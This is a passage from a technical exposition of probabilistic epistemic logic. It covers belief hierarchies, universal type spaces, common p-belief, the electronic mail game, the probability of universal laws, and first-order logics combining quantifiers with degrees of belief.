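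In the same model, two agents' nested beliefs do not collapse at any depth. Whether it will rain depends only on the digits numbered 0. If the truth of a sentence depends only on digits numbered up to k, then the probability an agent gives it depends only on digits numbered up to k + 1, because the next digits determine which of the earlier ones the agent sees. A sentence of depth k therefore can't depend on any digit beyond number k. The sentence "a₅ is 1", written out with belief operators, has depth 5 and depends on digit 5, so no sentence of depth 4 or less is equivalent to it. The same argument works for every other depth. Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs about her own, and so on, can therefore differ at any level while all lower levels stay the same.

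Hart and colleagues conclude from this that a language with a finite alphabet can't name every state, because it has only countably many finite expressions. So if we say that the agents "know the model", we cannot mean that they could describe every state in it.

### Knowledge and certainty

Zhou's language contains certainty, L(1, φ), but not knowledge. In the Harsanyi type spaces, where agents are introspective, we can add a knowledge operator K in only one way if K must obey the knowledge axioms of Fagin and Halpern's logic and Ann must know her own degrees of belief and be certain of whatever she knows.

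Suppose that K and K′ both meet these conditions, and that Ann K-knows that it will rain.

1. She K-knows that she K-knows it, so she is certain that she K-knows it.
2. Both operators give her knowledge of her own certainties, so she K′-knows that she is certain of K-knowing it.
3. She can be certain of K-knowing something only if she does K-know it. If she did not, she would K-know that she did not, and would be certain of that instead. So she K′-knows that she K-knows that it will rain.
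4. Whatever she K-knows is true, so she K′-knows that it will rain.

The argument also works from K′ to K, so the two operators agree. Di Tillio and colleagues describe the only operator that remains. Under it, Ann knows an event if the event contains every state in which her measure is the one she actually has, so her beliefs determine what she knows.

Yet no sentence built from belief operators expresses what she knows, as we saw earlier. To show why, Zhou uses an example from Aumann and Heifetz with two type spaces. The first has a single state, in which it rains and both Ann and Bob are certain of that state. The second has two:

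| State | Weather | Ann is certain of | Bob is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | rain | w | w |
| w′ | dry | w | w′ |

In both the single state of the first space and w in the second, it rains and each agent gives probability 1 to that state. The truth of a belief sentence there depends only on what is true in the same state, so every sentence built from R and belief operators has the same truth value in both. In the first space Ann knows that Bob is certain of rain, since there is no other state. In the second she doesn't know this, because her beliefs would be the same in w′, where Bob is certain that it will stay dry. She doesn't even know that it will rain. Her knowledge in w depends on w′, but the belief sentences don't, because both agents give w′ probability 0 there.

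## Infinitely many levels of belief, and common belief

Every sentence with belief operators has a finite depth, but two agents' beliefs about each other have no last level. Sentences can describe each level in turn. Statements about all the levels at once, which economists and philosophers often need, are harder to express.

### From one state to a whole hierarchy

A belief hierarchy lists an agent's beliefs level by level. Ann's first-order belief is a probability measure over the facts, which here are the four combinations of rain and forecast. Her second-order belief is a measure over combinations of the facts with Bob's first-order belief. Her third-order belief covers the facts and Bob's first two orders of belief, and so on. Each higher level includes the facts again because Ann may think Bob's beliefs are correlated with them, as they are when he has read the forecast.

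The levels have to agree where they overlap. If Ann gives rain 0.5 at the first level, she can't give 0.4 to "rain, and Bob gives rain 0.8" and 0.3 to "rain, and Bob gives rain 0.2" at the second, because rain would then have at least 0.7. A hierarchy is coherent if summing the probabilities at each level over whatever the level below leaves out gives the probabilities at the level below. In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet (1998) list two further requirements: introspection, and certainty that everyone meets all three. Without the last one, Ann could have coherent beliefs and still give some probability to Bob's being incoherent.

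A single state of a type space generates a coherent hierarchy of beliefs for every agent. For example, in state 1 of the eight-state table, Ann is unsure whether Bob has looked at the forecast.

1. For her first-order belief, we add the probabilities of states with the same facts, which gives back the four numbers of her original table.
2. For her second-order belief, we also need Bob's first-order belief in every state, which depends on his type. No two states have both the same facts and the same type for Bob, so Ann's second-order belief consists of the table's eight probabilities.
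3. Her third-order belief also covers what Bob thinks of her first-order belief. That belief is the same in all eight states, so Bob is always certain of it, and the eight numbers stay as they are. The same holds at every higher level.

The result is coherent because every level adds up the same eight numbers in larger or smaller groups.

Heifetz and Samet compare two ways of describing beliefs, hierarchies and types. A hierarchy refers only to the facts and to beliefs built from them, so it makes sense to ask for the set of all hierarchies. But a hierarchy is an infinite list of measures, which is awkward to calculate with. A type needs only one measure, but it exists only within a type space that somebody chose. For example, in the eight-state table, Bob never assigns rain probability 0.65, so Ann cannot consider it possible that he does.

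### One space for every hierarchy

A universal type space would remove this limitation. Every other type space with the same facts and agents can be mapped into it in exactly one way that preserves all facts and beliefs. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, constructed one whose states combine the facts with a coherent hierarchy for each agent. They also showed that models with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind. Their proof requires the facts to form a compact space, as any finite set of facts does.

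The hard step is to turn Ann's hierarchy into a single measure over the facts and Bob's hierarchies. Her hierarchy gives a probability to every event about finitely many levels of Bob's beliefs, but some events concern all the levels together. Kolmogorov's extension theorem supplies the missing probabilities if the facts form a suitable space. According to Oyama's *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (2015), this is why Brandenburger and Dekel's 1993 version of the construction assumes a complete and separable metric space. The real numbers form such a space, so this version covers facts such as an unknown price.

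Heifetz and Samet avoided such conditions by building their universal space from all the hierarchies that arise in some state of some type space. Each hierarchy takes its measure from the type space where it arose. If the same hierarchy arises in two type spaces, the two measures agree on every event about finitely many levels. They must then agree on all other events too, because they are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

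They also built the same space from sentences instead of hierarchies, describing each state by the set of all sentences true there. The sentences are formed from the facts using "not", "and" and belief operators with every threshold from 0 to 1. Two types in the space therefore differ only if some sentence of finite depth is true of one and false of the other.

### Coherent beliefs without a type

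For unusual sets of facts, a coherent hierarchy may not correspond to any type. *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (Heifetz and Samet, 1999) adapts an example that Andersen and Jessen published in 1948. The example uses a shrinking sequence of sets of numbers between 0 and 1, with no number belonging to all of them. Each set is scattered so thoroughly that we can treat a number drawn at random from the whole interval as belonging to it.

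For each n, drawing a number from the nth set and writing it down n times gives a probability distribution over lists of n entries. These distributions agree on the entries they share. But no distribution over infinite lists agrees with all of them, because every entry would have to equal a single number that belongs to all the sets, and there is no such number.

Heifetz and Samet turn the list into beliefs. The first entry is a fact, the second a fact of which Bob is certain, the third a fact of which Bob is certain that Ann is certain, and so on, with some rearrangement so that one set of facts serves at every level. Ann's probabilities for the first n entries form a coherent hierarchy, but no single measure on the whole list agrees with all of them. To get from the coherent hierarchies to the universal space, Heifetz and Samet delete those without a measure, then those whose measure gives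 positive probability to deleted ones. They repeat this until nothing changes, if necessary through infinitely many rounds. The problem does not arise in the example of Ann and Bob's weather, because finitely many atoms allow only finitely many combinations of facts.

Countable additivity is an assumption about the agents. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, a standard foundation for degrees of belief, imply only finite additivity. Under finite additivity, Ann can be certain of each of infinitely many statements about Bob and still give probability 0 to their all being true. Similarly, if a "random whole number" has probability 0 of taking any particular value, we are certain that it exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2, and so on, though no whole number exceeds them all.

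Ann's beliefs at the finite levels then no longer determine her beliefs about all those levels together, so her hierarchy needs another level after all the finite ones, and more after that. *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces* (Meier, 2006) shows that if there are at least two agents and two possible facts, then however far we extend the levels, some states agree on all of them but differ at a later one. The paper also shows that a universal space exists if we fix in advance how many events a single "and" may combine, but not if every set of states has to count as an event.

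All these spaces give every agent beliefs at every level, although people seldom think more than a few levels deep. *All Types Naive and Canny* (Heifetz and Kets, 2012) constructs a type space that includes both agents with a finite depth of reasoning and infinite-depth agents who consider finite-depth opponents possible.

### Why no finite sentence expresses common belief

It is common belief that it will rain if everyone is certain of it, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* traces the corresponding hierarchy for knowledge to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer and calls it the standard analysis. Let B φ abbreviate "L_Ann(1, φ) and L_Bob(1, φ)". Common belief in rain then requires every item on the list

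B R, B B R, B B B R, …

Each item is a sentence, and the nth has depth n. To show that no single sentence is equivalent to the whole list, we use a type space in which doubt about the rain lies a few steps away:

| State | Weather | Ann is certain of | Bob is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dry | state 0 | state 0 |
| 1 | rain | state 0 | state 1 |
| 2 | rain | state 2 | state 1 |
| 3 | rain | state 2 | state 3 |
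| 4 | rain | state 4 | state 3 |

We can extend the table in the same pattern as far as we like. In state 2 both agents are certain of rain, but Bob is certain of state 1, where Ann is certain that it is dry. So in state 2, B R is true and B B R is false. In general, the first m − 1 items on the list are true in state m and the next one is false, so rain is not common belief in any state.

Compare this with a type space that has only one state, in which it rains and both agents are certain of that state. There rain is common belief. But a sentence of depth k has the same truth value there as in every state of the table numbered above k:

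1. Sentences of depth 0 depend only on the weather, and it rains in every state above 0.
2. Let φ have depth k − 1, and suppose the claim holds for φ. In a state m above k, Ann is certain of state m or state m − 1. Both are above k − 1, so φ has the same truth value there as in the one-state space. L_Ann(r, φ) therefore does too, and the same goes for Bob.
3. Joining sentences with "not" and "and" preserves the agreement.

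A sentence of depth 5 has the same truth value in state 6 as in the one-state space, but common belief in rain holds in only one of them, so the sentence cannot express it. The same argument works for any depth. It needs a different state for each sentence, because state 6 still differs from the one-state space on the sixth item of the list. As with "rain is more probable than a wet forecast" in a language of thresholds, the sentences together determine whether common belief holds, but no single sentence expresses it.

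### The electronic mail game

Levels of belief far above those that anyone would mention can affect what agents should do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) gives the best-known example. In a version with simplified payoffs, Ann and Bob face either situation a, with probability 0.51, or situation b, with probability 0.49 (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses the same figures). Each chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice.

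- Choosing A pays 2 if the other also chooses A and the situation is a, and otherwise 0.
- Choosing B pays 2 if the other also chooses B and the situation is b. Otherwise it costs 4.

Only Ann learns which situation it is. In situation b, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's, and each computer confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

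| Situation | Sent by Ann's computer | Sent by Bob's computer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.0490 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.49 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0441 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0.49 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0397 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 0.49 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0357 |

The table goes on without end. We can now work out the best choice for each number on each screen:

1. If Ann sees 0, the situation is a, and she chooses A.
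2. If Bob sees 0, he gives a the probability 0.51 / 0.559 = 0.91, so he chooses A.
3. If Ann sees 1, she knows the situation is b, but either her message or Bob's reply got lost. The probability that hers did is 0.049 / 0.0931 = 0.526, and in that case Bob sees 0 and chooses A. At best, then, B is worth 2 × 0.474 − 4 × 0.526 = −1.16 to her. Choosing A pays 0, so she chooses A.
4. If Bob sees 1, he knows the situation is b, and by the same arithmetic Ann sees 1 with probability 0.526. She would then choose A, so he does too.

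The same argument applies to every number of messages, so both choose A even after twenty messages each, although the situation is certainly b and they could both gain by choosing B. More reliable mail doesn't help, because if messages get lost with probability 0.01, the probability of 0.526 falls only to 0.503, and it always stays above one half. If someone announced b to both of them together, choosing B would be best for each if the other also chose it.

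Every message that arrives adds a level to what the players know about each other's knowledge. Rubinstein concludes that having even a large finite number of these levels is very different from having common knowledge, and he calls the example paradoxical.

### Common p-belief

In the mail game Ann and Bob never have common certainty, but we can ask how close they come to it. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced the idea and defined it without the infinite list. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone gives it probability at least p. An event E is common p-belief in a state exactly when the state belongs to some p-evident event F such that everyone gives E probability at least p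 whenever F occurs. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extends this definition to agents with uncountably many possible signals.

In the mail game, let F be the event that Ann's first message arrived. Whenever F occurs, Bob is certain of it and Ann gives it probability at least 0.474, so F is 0.47-evident. Both then also know that the situation is b. So each believes with probability at least 0.47 that both know b, believes with probability at least 0.47 that both believe this, and so on through every level. This makes b common 0.47-belief whenever F occurs.

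With p = 0.5, however, Ann's first message must have arrived for both to give b probability at least 0.5. Bob's reply must also have arrived for both to give probability at least 0.5 to that shared belief, and each further level requires one more message. Since the exchange always ends, b is never common 0.5-belief.

Under the payoffs above, an agent should choose B only if she assigns probability of at least 2/3 to the situation being b and the other agent choosing B. If we reduce the loss from a failed B from 4 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/3, which is less than 0.474. Each agent then does best by choosing B whenever her computer has sent a message, if the other does the same. So cooperation in this game depends on how large p is, and if p is too small, no number of messages is enough. Kajii and Morris report that for p close enough to 1, economic outcomes resemble those under common knowledge.

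To prove the converse half of the theorem, we must show that the set of states where E is common p-belief is p-evident. In such a state, everyone assigns each level of the infinite list probability at least p. Each level implies the one before it, so, by countable additivity, everyone also assigns probability at least p to all the levels holding together.

Common p-belief is sensitive to small errors, as another example from Kajii and Morris shows. Two people each read a number on a circular scale of circumference 1. If their readings always match, any event about the reading is common p-belief whenever it occurs. Now suppose the readings can differ by up to 0.01, p is 0.9, and the event is that the number lies outside a short stretch of the scale. Someone whose reading is close to the stretch gives the event a probability below 0.9. Someone whose reading is slightly further away believes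 the event, but gives a probability below 0.9 to the other person believing it. With every level of belief, the region where belief fails grows by 0.008 on each side. After about sixty levels it covers the whole circle, so the event is never common 0.9-belief.

Exactly which statements are in the infinite list also matters when p is below 1. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) compares common p-belief with an alternating version, in which Ann believes E, Ann believes that Bob believes E, Ann believes that Bob believes that Ann believes E, and so on, and likewise starting from Bob. Its example has six equally likely states. Ann can tell only which of the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. Let E be the event {1, 2, 3} and p be 0.6.

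Both agents give E a probability of at least 0.6 in states 1 and 3. They both give the event {1, 3} at least 0.6 only in state 3, and Bob never gives state 3 more than 1/3, so E is not common 0.6-belief in any state. Yet every statement of the alternating version is true in state 3. The versions differ because an agent can give two statements a probability of 0.6 each but give less than 0.6 to both being true. An agent who is certain of each statement is also certain of both, so the two versions coincide at p = 1.

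### A symbol for common belief

The proof about finite depth covers common p-belief as well, because every agent in its type spaces is certain of a single state, so giving a sentence any positive probability amounts to being certain of it. The most direct remedy is to add a new operator C to the language, where C φ is true in exactly the states where φ is common belief. A finite set of rules can govern C because evident events need no infinite list:

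- C φ implies B(φ and C φ).
- If ψ provably implies B(φ and ψ), then ψ implies C φ.

In the second rule, ψ describes an evident event. If everyone is certain of both rain and ψ whenever ψ is true, then rain is common belief whenever ψ is true.

With this operator, we can write "it is common belief that it will rain" as a single sentence, C R. The infinite list B R, B B R, B B B R, … guarantees C R, but no proof can derive C R from the list. A proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite part of the list is true together with "not C R" in some state of the table with states 0, 1, 2 and so on, if we continue the table far enough. *Common belief in monotonic epistemic logic* (1996) concludes that a logic with only finite conjunctions cannot express the full content of common belief.

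### Bounds that no probability satisfies

The same gap occurs with one agent, one atomic proposition and no operator for common belief. Heifetz and Mongin consider an infinite set of statements: "the probability of rain is at least one half minus r" for every positive fraction r, together with "the probability of rain is less than one half".

Any finite part of the list can be satisfied. If its bounds are 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499, a probability of 0.4995 satisfies them all and is still below one half. But no real number satisfies the complete list, since a number below one half falls short of it by some positive amount and so violates the bound for any r smaller than that amount. An infinitesimal shortfall would satisfy every bound, but probabilities are real numbers.

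For this reason Heifetz and Mongin's completeness theorem covers only single sentences. Strong completeness would require that any conclusion guaranteed by a set of sentences, even an infinite set, can be proved from that set. The infinite list of bounds guarantees "the probability of rain is at least one half", but no finite part of the list does, and a finite proof can use only a finite part. Better axioms would not help, because the same problem arises in every system with finite sentences and finite proofs.

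The gap also affects how logicians build models out of sentences. Heifetz and Mongin's proof builds states from consistent lists of finitely many sentences. To build a canonical model, logicians instead draw the lists from the whole language, and some of these lists contain all the bounds together with "less than one half". In such a state, no number can be the agent's probability for rain.

*From Type Spaces to Probability Frames and Back, via Language* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2017) avoids this with a construction like Aumann's, which admits only lists whose sentences can all be true together. The paper shows that the resulting canonical model is essentially a universal type space, so logicians and game theorists had been constructing the same object. The universal space depends on the language, because states in which the same sentences are true merge into one.

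A more radical remedy allows infinitely long sentences. Bjorndahl and Halpern describe a logic of this kind by Meier, with infinite conjunctions and disjunctions and with rules that can take infinitely many premises. In this logic, the single sentence "B R and B B R and B B B R and …" expresses common belief in rain. An infinite conjunction of the bounds implies "at least one half", so the list that caused the trouble is now contradictory. If the rules derive no contradiction from a set of sentences, then all of those sentences are true together in some state.

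According to Bjorndahl and Halpern, Meier's canonical model is nevertheless essentially the same as the one they obtain from finite sentences. The longer sentences therefore don't distinguish any states that the finite ones can't. They do let us describe, in one sentence, sets of states that previously needed an infinite list. But nobody can write such a sentence out in full. We can only give its pattern, "B applied n times to R, for every n", which uses a quantifier over numbers.

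## Statements about "all" and "some", alone and inside beliefs

First-order logic can express that all ravens are black in one sentence, "for all x, if x is a raven, then x is black". No finite combination of atoms such as "raven 1 is black" covers an unlimited number of ravens. An agent who reasons with the first-order sentence must decide how strongly to believe it.

### The probability of a universal law

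Laplace's *rule of succession*, from the eighteenth century, is the classic way to learn from repeated cases. If we know nothing about the proportion of ravens that are black and treat all proportions as equally probable, then after m black ravens in a row, the next one is black with probability (m + 1)/(m + 2). *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes Laplace's best-known use of the rule. Laplace took history to have begun 1,826,213 days earlier, and since the sun had risen on every one of those days, he offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again.

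The rule makes us confident about the next raven but not about all ravens. Under Laplace's assumption, the number of black ravens among the first n is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to n, so the first n are all black with probability 1/(n + 1). Given that the first n are black, the probability that the first N are all black is therefore

[1/(N + 1)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

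After 99 black ravens, the next is black with probability 100/101, or about 0.99. The next 900 are all black with probability 100/1000 = 0.1, and the next 9,900 with probability 0.01. As the number of future ravens grows without limit, the probability that they are all black falls to zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) calls this consequence apparently counterintuitive. Seeing more black ravens can't change it, because the law that all ravens are black has a prior probability of zero, and conditioning multiplies that prior by some factor, which leaves it at zero.

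The philosopher C. D. Broad derived the figure (n + 1)/(N + 1) in 1918 for a finite population, treating ravens as balls drawn from an urn without replacement. According to Zabell, Broad's contemporaries saw the result as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability, and it prompted early work by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, who wanted scientific laws to start with a positive probability.

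Suppose we give the law "all ravens are black" a prior of 0.01 and spread the other 0.99 evenly over the proportions, as Laplace did. If the law is true, 99 black ravens in a row are certain. Otherwise they have probability 1/100. After seeing them, our probability for the law is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.50.

The probability that the next 900 ravens are all black is now 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.55, compared with 0.1 in Laplace's calculation. After 999 black ravens, the probability of the law reaches 0.91, and a single white raven reduces it to zero. Both calculations use the same observations, and both priors obey the rules of probability, so those rules do not settle whether experience can support a universal law.

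### Carnap, Hintikka and the Gaifman condition

Carnap hoped to find suitable priors by examining the sentences of a formal language. One candidate prior gives every state the same probability, as in Van Horn's counting rule. If we have one atom for each of 100 ravens, stating that it is black, and learn that the first 99 are black, the two remaining states differ only in the colour of the last raven. The probability that it is black is still 1/2, as it was before the 99 observations.

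Carnap therefore developed a family of priors with a parameter λ, which controls how slowly we learn. With two colours, after n ravens of which k were black, the next is black with probability

(k + λ/2)/(n + λ).

Setting λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. With λ = 10, 99 black ravens raise the probability that the next is black to 104/109, or 0.95, and as λ grows without limit the rule approaches counting states. For every λ above zero, the law that all ravens are black has probability zero if there are infinitely many ravens. With λ = 0, a single black raven makes us certain that all ravens are black. Carnap accepted that the law has probability zero when λ is above zero, arguing that we can make predictions without laws. For example, an engineer building a bridge needs a law of mechanics to hold only for that bridge.

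In the 1960s the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka found priors that do support laws. He gave positive probability to sentences that list which kinds of things exist. With the properties "raven" and "black", there are four kinds: black ravens, non-black ravens, black things that are not ravens, and things that are neither. At least one kind must exist, which leaves 15 possible lists. "All ravens are black" is true in the seven that omit non-black ravens, so the law has positive probability whenever one of those lists does. If we keep meeting the other three kinds and never a non-black raven, the probability of the list with exactly those three kinds approaches 1.

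Assigning a probability to a quantified sentence also requires connecting it to the sentences about single ravens. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the probability of "for all x, F(x)" should be the limit of the probabilities of

F(a₁), F(a₁) and F(a₂), F(a₁) and F(a₂) and F(a₃), …,

where a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are all the names in the language. The universal sentence implies each of these conjunctions, so its probability can never be above the limit. It could be below the limit if some ravens had no name, since all the named ravens might be black and an unnamed one white. The Gaifman condition excludes this.

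The condition is compatible with both raven calculations. Under Laplace's prior, the law's probability is 0, the limit of 1/(n + 1). Under the other prior, it is 0.01, the limit of 0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1). Whenever the law has positive probability, the condition also ensures that we can learn it. After n black ravens, the law's probability is P(law) divided by P(the first n are black). This ratio approaches 1 because the divisor approaches P(law).

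Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extend this to higher-order logic, in which quantifiers can also range over properties and functions. They want a prior that excludes as little as possible in advance. The strongest version of this requirement, which they call the strong Cournot principle after the nineteenth-century mathematician, gives positive probability to every sentence that could be true. It conflicts with the Gaifman condition. Suppose the language names ravens only by counting from raven 1, and consider this sentence:

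Raven 1 is black, the next raven after any black raven is black, and some raven is not black.

This sentence could be true if one raven has no name, but every named raven would then be black, so the Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability zero. Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken the Cournot principle, requiring positive probability only for sentences that can be true when any exception to a general statement has a name. They construct a prior that satisfies both conditions. A Bayesian can therefore have coherent degrees of belief in every sentence with quantifiers and can become nearly certain of a true universal law, though many other priors would also allow this.

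### Most birds and one bird

"Most birds fly" and "Tweety probably flies" both involve a probability of flying, but of different kinds. Halpern, in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, gives each its own measure. For most birds, the measure is over objects, as if we picked a bird at random. For Tweety, it is over states, and it represents someone's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes "more than 75% of all birds fly" as

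Px(Fly(x) given Bird(x)) > 3/4,

and "the probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9" as

P(Fly(Tweety)) > 0.9.

The x after the first P is a bound variable, like the x in "for all x". Binding x removes Chapman's difficulty that "snark" is a category and so has no probability, because Px(Boojum(x) given Snark(x)) = 0.4 is a complete sentence about the proportion of snarks that are boojums. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) write proportions between double bars, as in ‖Fly(x) given Bird(x)‖ₓ. This notation is harder to confuse with Ann's probability P_Ann.

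A statement about the proportion of birds that fly is true or false in a single state, since it depends only on how many birds there are and how many of them fly. A degree of belief depends on the whole set of states and the probability measure over it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a vase holds four black and four white marbles, and someone adds a ninth, which is black or white with probability 1/2 each. The proportion of black marbles is 5/9 if the ninth is black and 4/9 if it is white. If Ann did not see the ninth marble, her degree of belief that it is black is 1/2 in both states.

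Halpern shows that one language can easily contain both kinds of probability. Ann's belief about the proportion is then a sentence with one kind inside the other:

P_Ann(‖Black(x)‖ₓ = 5/9) = 1/2.

The laws of probability do not require a degree of belief to match a proportion. If Ann knows that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice, she can still coherently assign probability 0.3 to Eric having hepatitis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the proportion from the narrowest class for which there are suitable statistics. Bacchus and colleagues derive the same answer in simple cases by a method they call random worlds. They take a population of N individuals, treat every possible arrangement of facts about them as equally likely, keep the arrangements that fit what Ann knows, and let N grow.

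This gives 0.8 for Eric because Ann's information does not distinguish him from the other patients with jaundice. He is each of them in equally many of the remaining arrangements, and 80% of them have hepatitis. Bacchus and colleagues write "approximately 0.8" instead of "exactly 0.8" because an exact figure would imply that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five. They can also express "birds typically fly" by saying that the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1. But because the method counts arrangements equally, observing single cases does not change the probabilities it gives to other cases. After 99 black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is still 1/2.

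### Who has the key

The position of a quantifier relative to a belief operator changes the meaning of a sentence. Suppose Ann is sure that one of her five housemates has the spare key, and gives each of them a probability of 0.2. Compare these two sentences:

- P_Ann(there is an x such that Key(x)) ≥ 0.9
- There is an x such that P_Ann(Key(x)) ≥ 0.9

The upper one means that Ann believes someone has the key, which is true. The lower one means that there is someone who Ann believes has the key, which is false because she gives no housemate a probability above 0.2 of having it. Philosophers call these the *de dicto* and *de re* readings of "Ann believes someone has the key".

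"For all" behaves similarly. For each housemate, Ann gives probability at least 0.8 to the statement that this person doesn't have the key, but she gives probability 0 to the statement that nobody has it.

If only five named housemates could have the key, a long "or" can replace the quantifier in both "Ann believes someone has the key" and "There is someone who Ann believes has the key". The "or" goes inside Ann's belief in the first sentence and outside it in the second. This stops working if a stranger may have the key. Suppose that in one situation Ann is certain that nobody has it, and in another she is certain that a stranger has it, one the language has no name for. In both situations she is certain that no named person has it, so every sentence about named people has the same truth value in both. But "Ann believes someone has the key" is true only in the second situation, so expressing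 it requires a quantifier.

With a second agent, the quantifier can go in more positions. Suppose either Carol or Dan has the key. In the first situation, Ann gives each of them probability 1/2, and she knows that Bob doesn't know who has it either. In the second, Ann didn't see who took the key, so she still gives each of them 1/2, but she knows that Bob saw. In the third, Ann and Bob both watched Carol take it, and each knows that the other saw, so Ann gives Carol probability 1.

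| Sentence | Bob has no idea | Bob saw, Ann did not | Both saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_Ann(P_Bob(there is an x: Key(x)) ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.9 | true | true | true |
| P_Ann(there is an x: P_Bob(Key(x)) ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.9 | false | true | true |
| There is an x: P_Ann(P_Bob(Key(x)) ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.9 | false | false | true |

In the middle situation, Ann is certain that Bob has someone in mind, but she isn't confident who it is. People rely on this distinction when they decide whom to ask. Ann should ask Bob here, but in the other two situations he can tell her nothing new.

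### Names, strangers and trusted friends

*A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) defines a language that contains all of these sentences. The language extends Fagin and Halpern's logic of knowledge and probability with quantifiers, and any operator can occur inside any other. A model contains a set of objects, and each state specifies which properties and relations the objects have there. "For all x, φ" is true in a state if φ is true there for every object. As in a type space, each agent has a probability measure in each state.

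Tomović and colleagues assume that every state has the same objects and that a name refers to the same object in every state. Without the second assumption, the law that whatever holds of everything holds of any named thing would fail. Suppose Ann knows that the thief has the key, but there is no particular person she knows has it. If "the thief" counted as a name, the law would lead from the true statement "for every x, Ann does not know that x has the key" to the false statement "Ann does not know that the thief has the key".

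Because the objects are fixed, all the agents know what exists. Ann can still be unsure how many people are in the house if we include everyone who might be there among the objects and add a property "is in the house". With fixed objects, the Barcan formula holds for knowledge, so if Ann knows of each person that he or she does not have the key, she knows that nobody has it. The housemates example shows that the formula fails for "gives at least 0.8". In this logic it can fail even for probability 1, because Tomović and colleagues require only finite additivity, which permits the "random whole number" that has probability 0 of taking any particular value.

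"Ann thinks everyone Bob trusts expects rain" requires one more step. A natural version is

P_Ann(for all x, if Bob trusts x, then P_x(R) ≥ 0.7) ≥ 0.6.

Here the variable x replaces an agent's name on the inner P. Tomović and colleagues do not allow this, because their agents are fixed labels on the operators and their quantifiers range over objects. If there are only a few agents, we can write one clause for each, such as "if Bob trusts Carol, then P_Carol(R) ≥ 0.7", and join the clauses with "and". Their language also has an operator for "everyone in group G", even for infinite groups. But G has the same members in every state, so G cannot stand for the people Bob trusts when Ann is unsure who they are.

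We could instead add a property "x expects rain" and quantify over that, but this has the same weakness as the atom C for Bob's confidence, because nothing in the logic connects the property to anyone's probabilities. A better option is to treat agents as objects and give each one a probability measure in each state. P_x(R) ≥ 0.7 is then true in a state if the agent x stands for gives rain a probability of at least 0.7 there. Logicians study languages of this kind, without probabilities, as term-modal logic.

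For example, suppose Ann knows that Carol gives rain 0.8 and Dan gives it 0.5. She gives probability 0.6 to Bob's trusting only Carol, 0.3 to his trusting both, and 0.1 to his trusting nobody. Everyone Bob trusts expects rain if he trusts only Carol, and also, trivially, if he trusts nobody. Ann's probability is therefore 0.7. If we add "and Bob trusts someone" inside her belief, it falls to 0.6. A further variation, "Ann thinks most of the people Bob trusts expect rain", needs a proportion inside her belief and each person's degree of belief inside the proportion:

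P_Ann(‖P_x(R) ≥ 0.7 given Bob trusts x‖ₓ > 1/2) ≥ 0.6.

### The cost in proof rules

Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that every sentence true in all models of ordinary first-order logic has a finite proof. A computer can therefore list all such sentences, although no program can decide for every sentence whether it is on the list. Heifetz and Mongin's rules for nested beliefs without quantifiers are also complete, meaning that they prove every sentence true in all models. Completeness is lost when probabilities are combined with quantifiers.

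Martín Abadi and Halpern presented this result in 1989 and published the full version in 1994. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) restates and sharpens the results. For degrees of belief, no computer program can list all the valid sentences, even if the language has only a single property, such as "has the key". For proportions, the same is true with a single relation between two objects, such as "trusts". A computer could list everything that a finite set of proof rules proves, so no such set can be complete.

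Deciding which sentences of the probability logic are valid is far harder than in ordinary logic. It is exactly as hard as deciding the truth of all statements that begin "for every set of real numbers" and then refer only to real numbers and whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as there are whole numbers or as many as there are real numbers. Its negation can be written as one of these statements, so some sentence of the probability logic is valid exactly if the hypothesis is false. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

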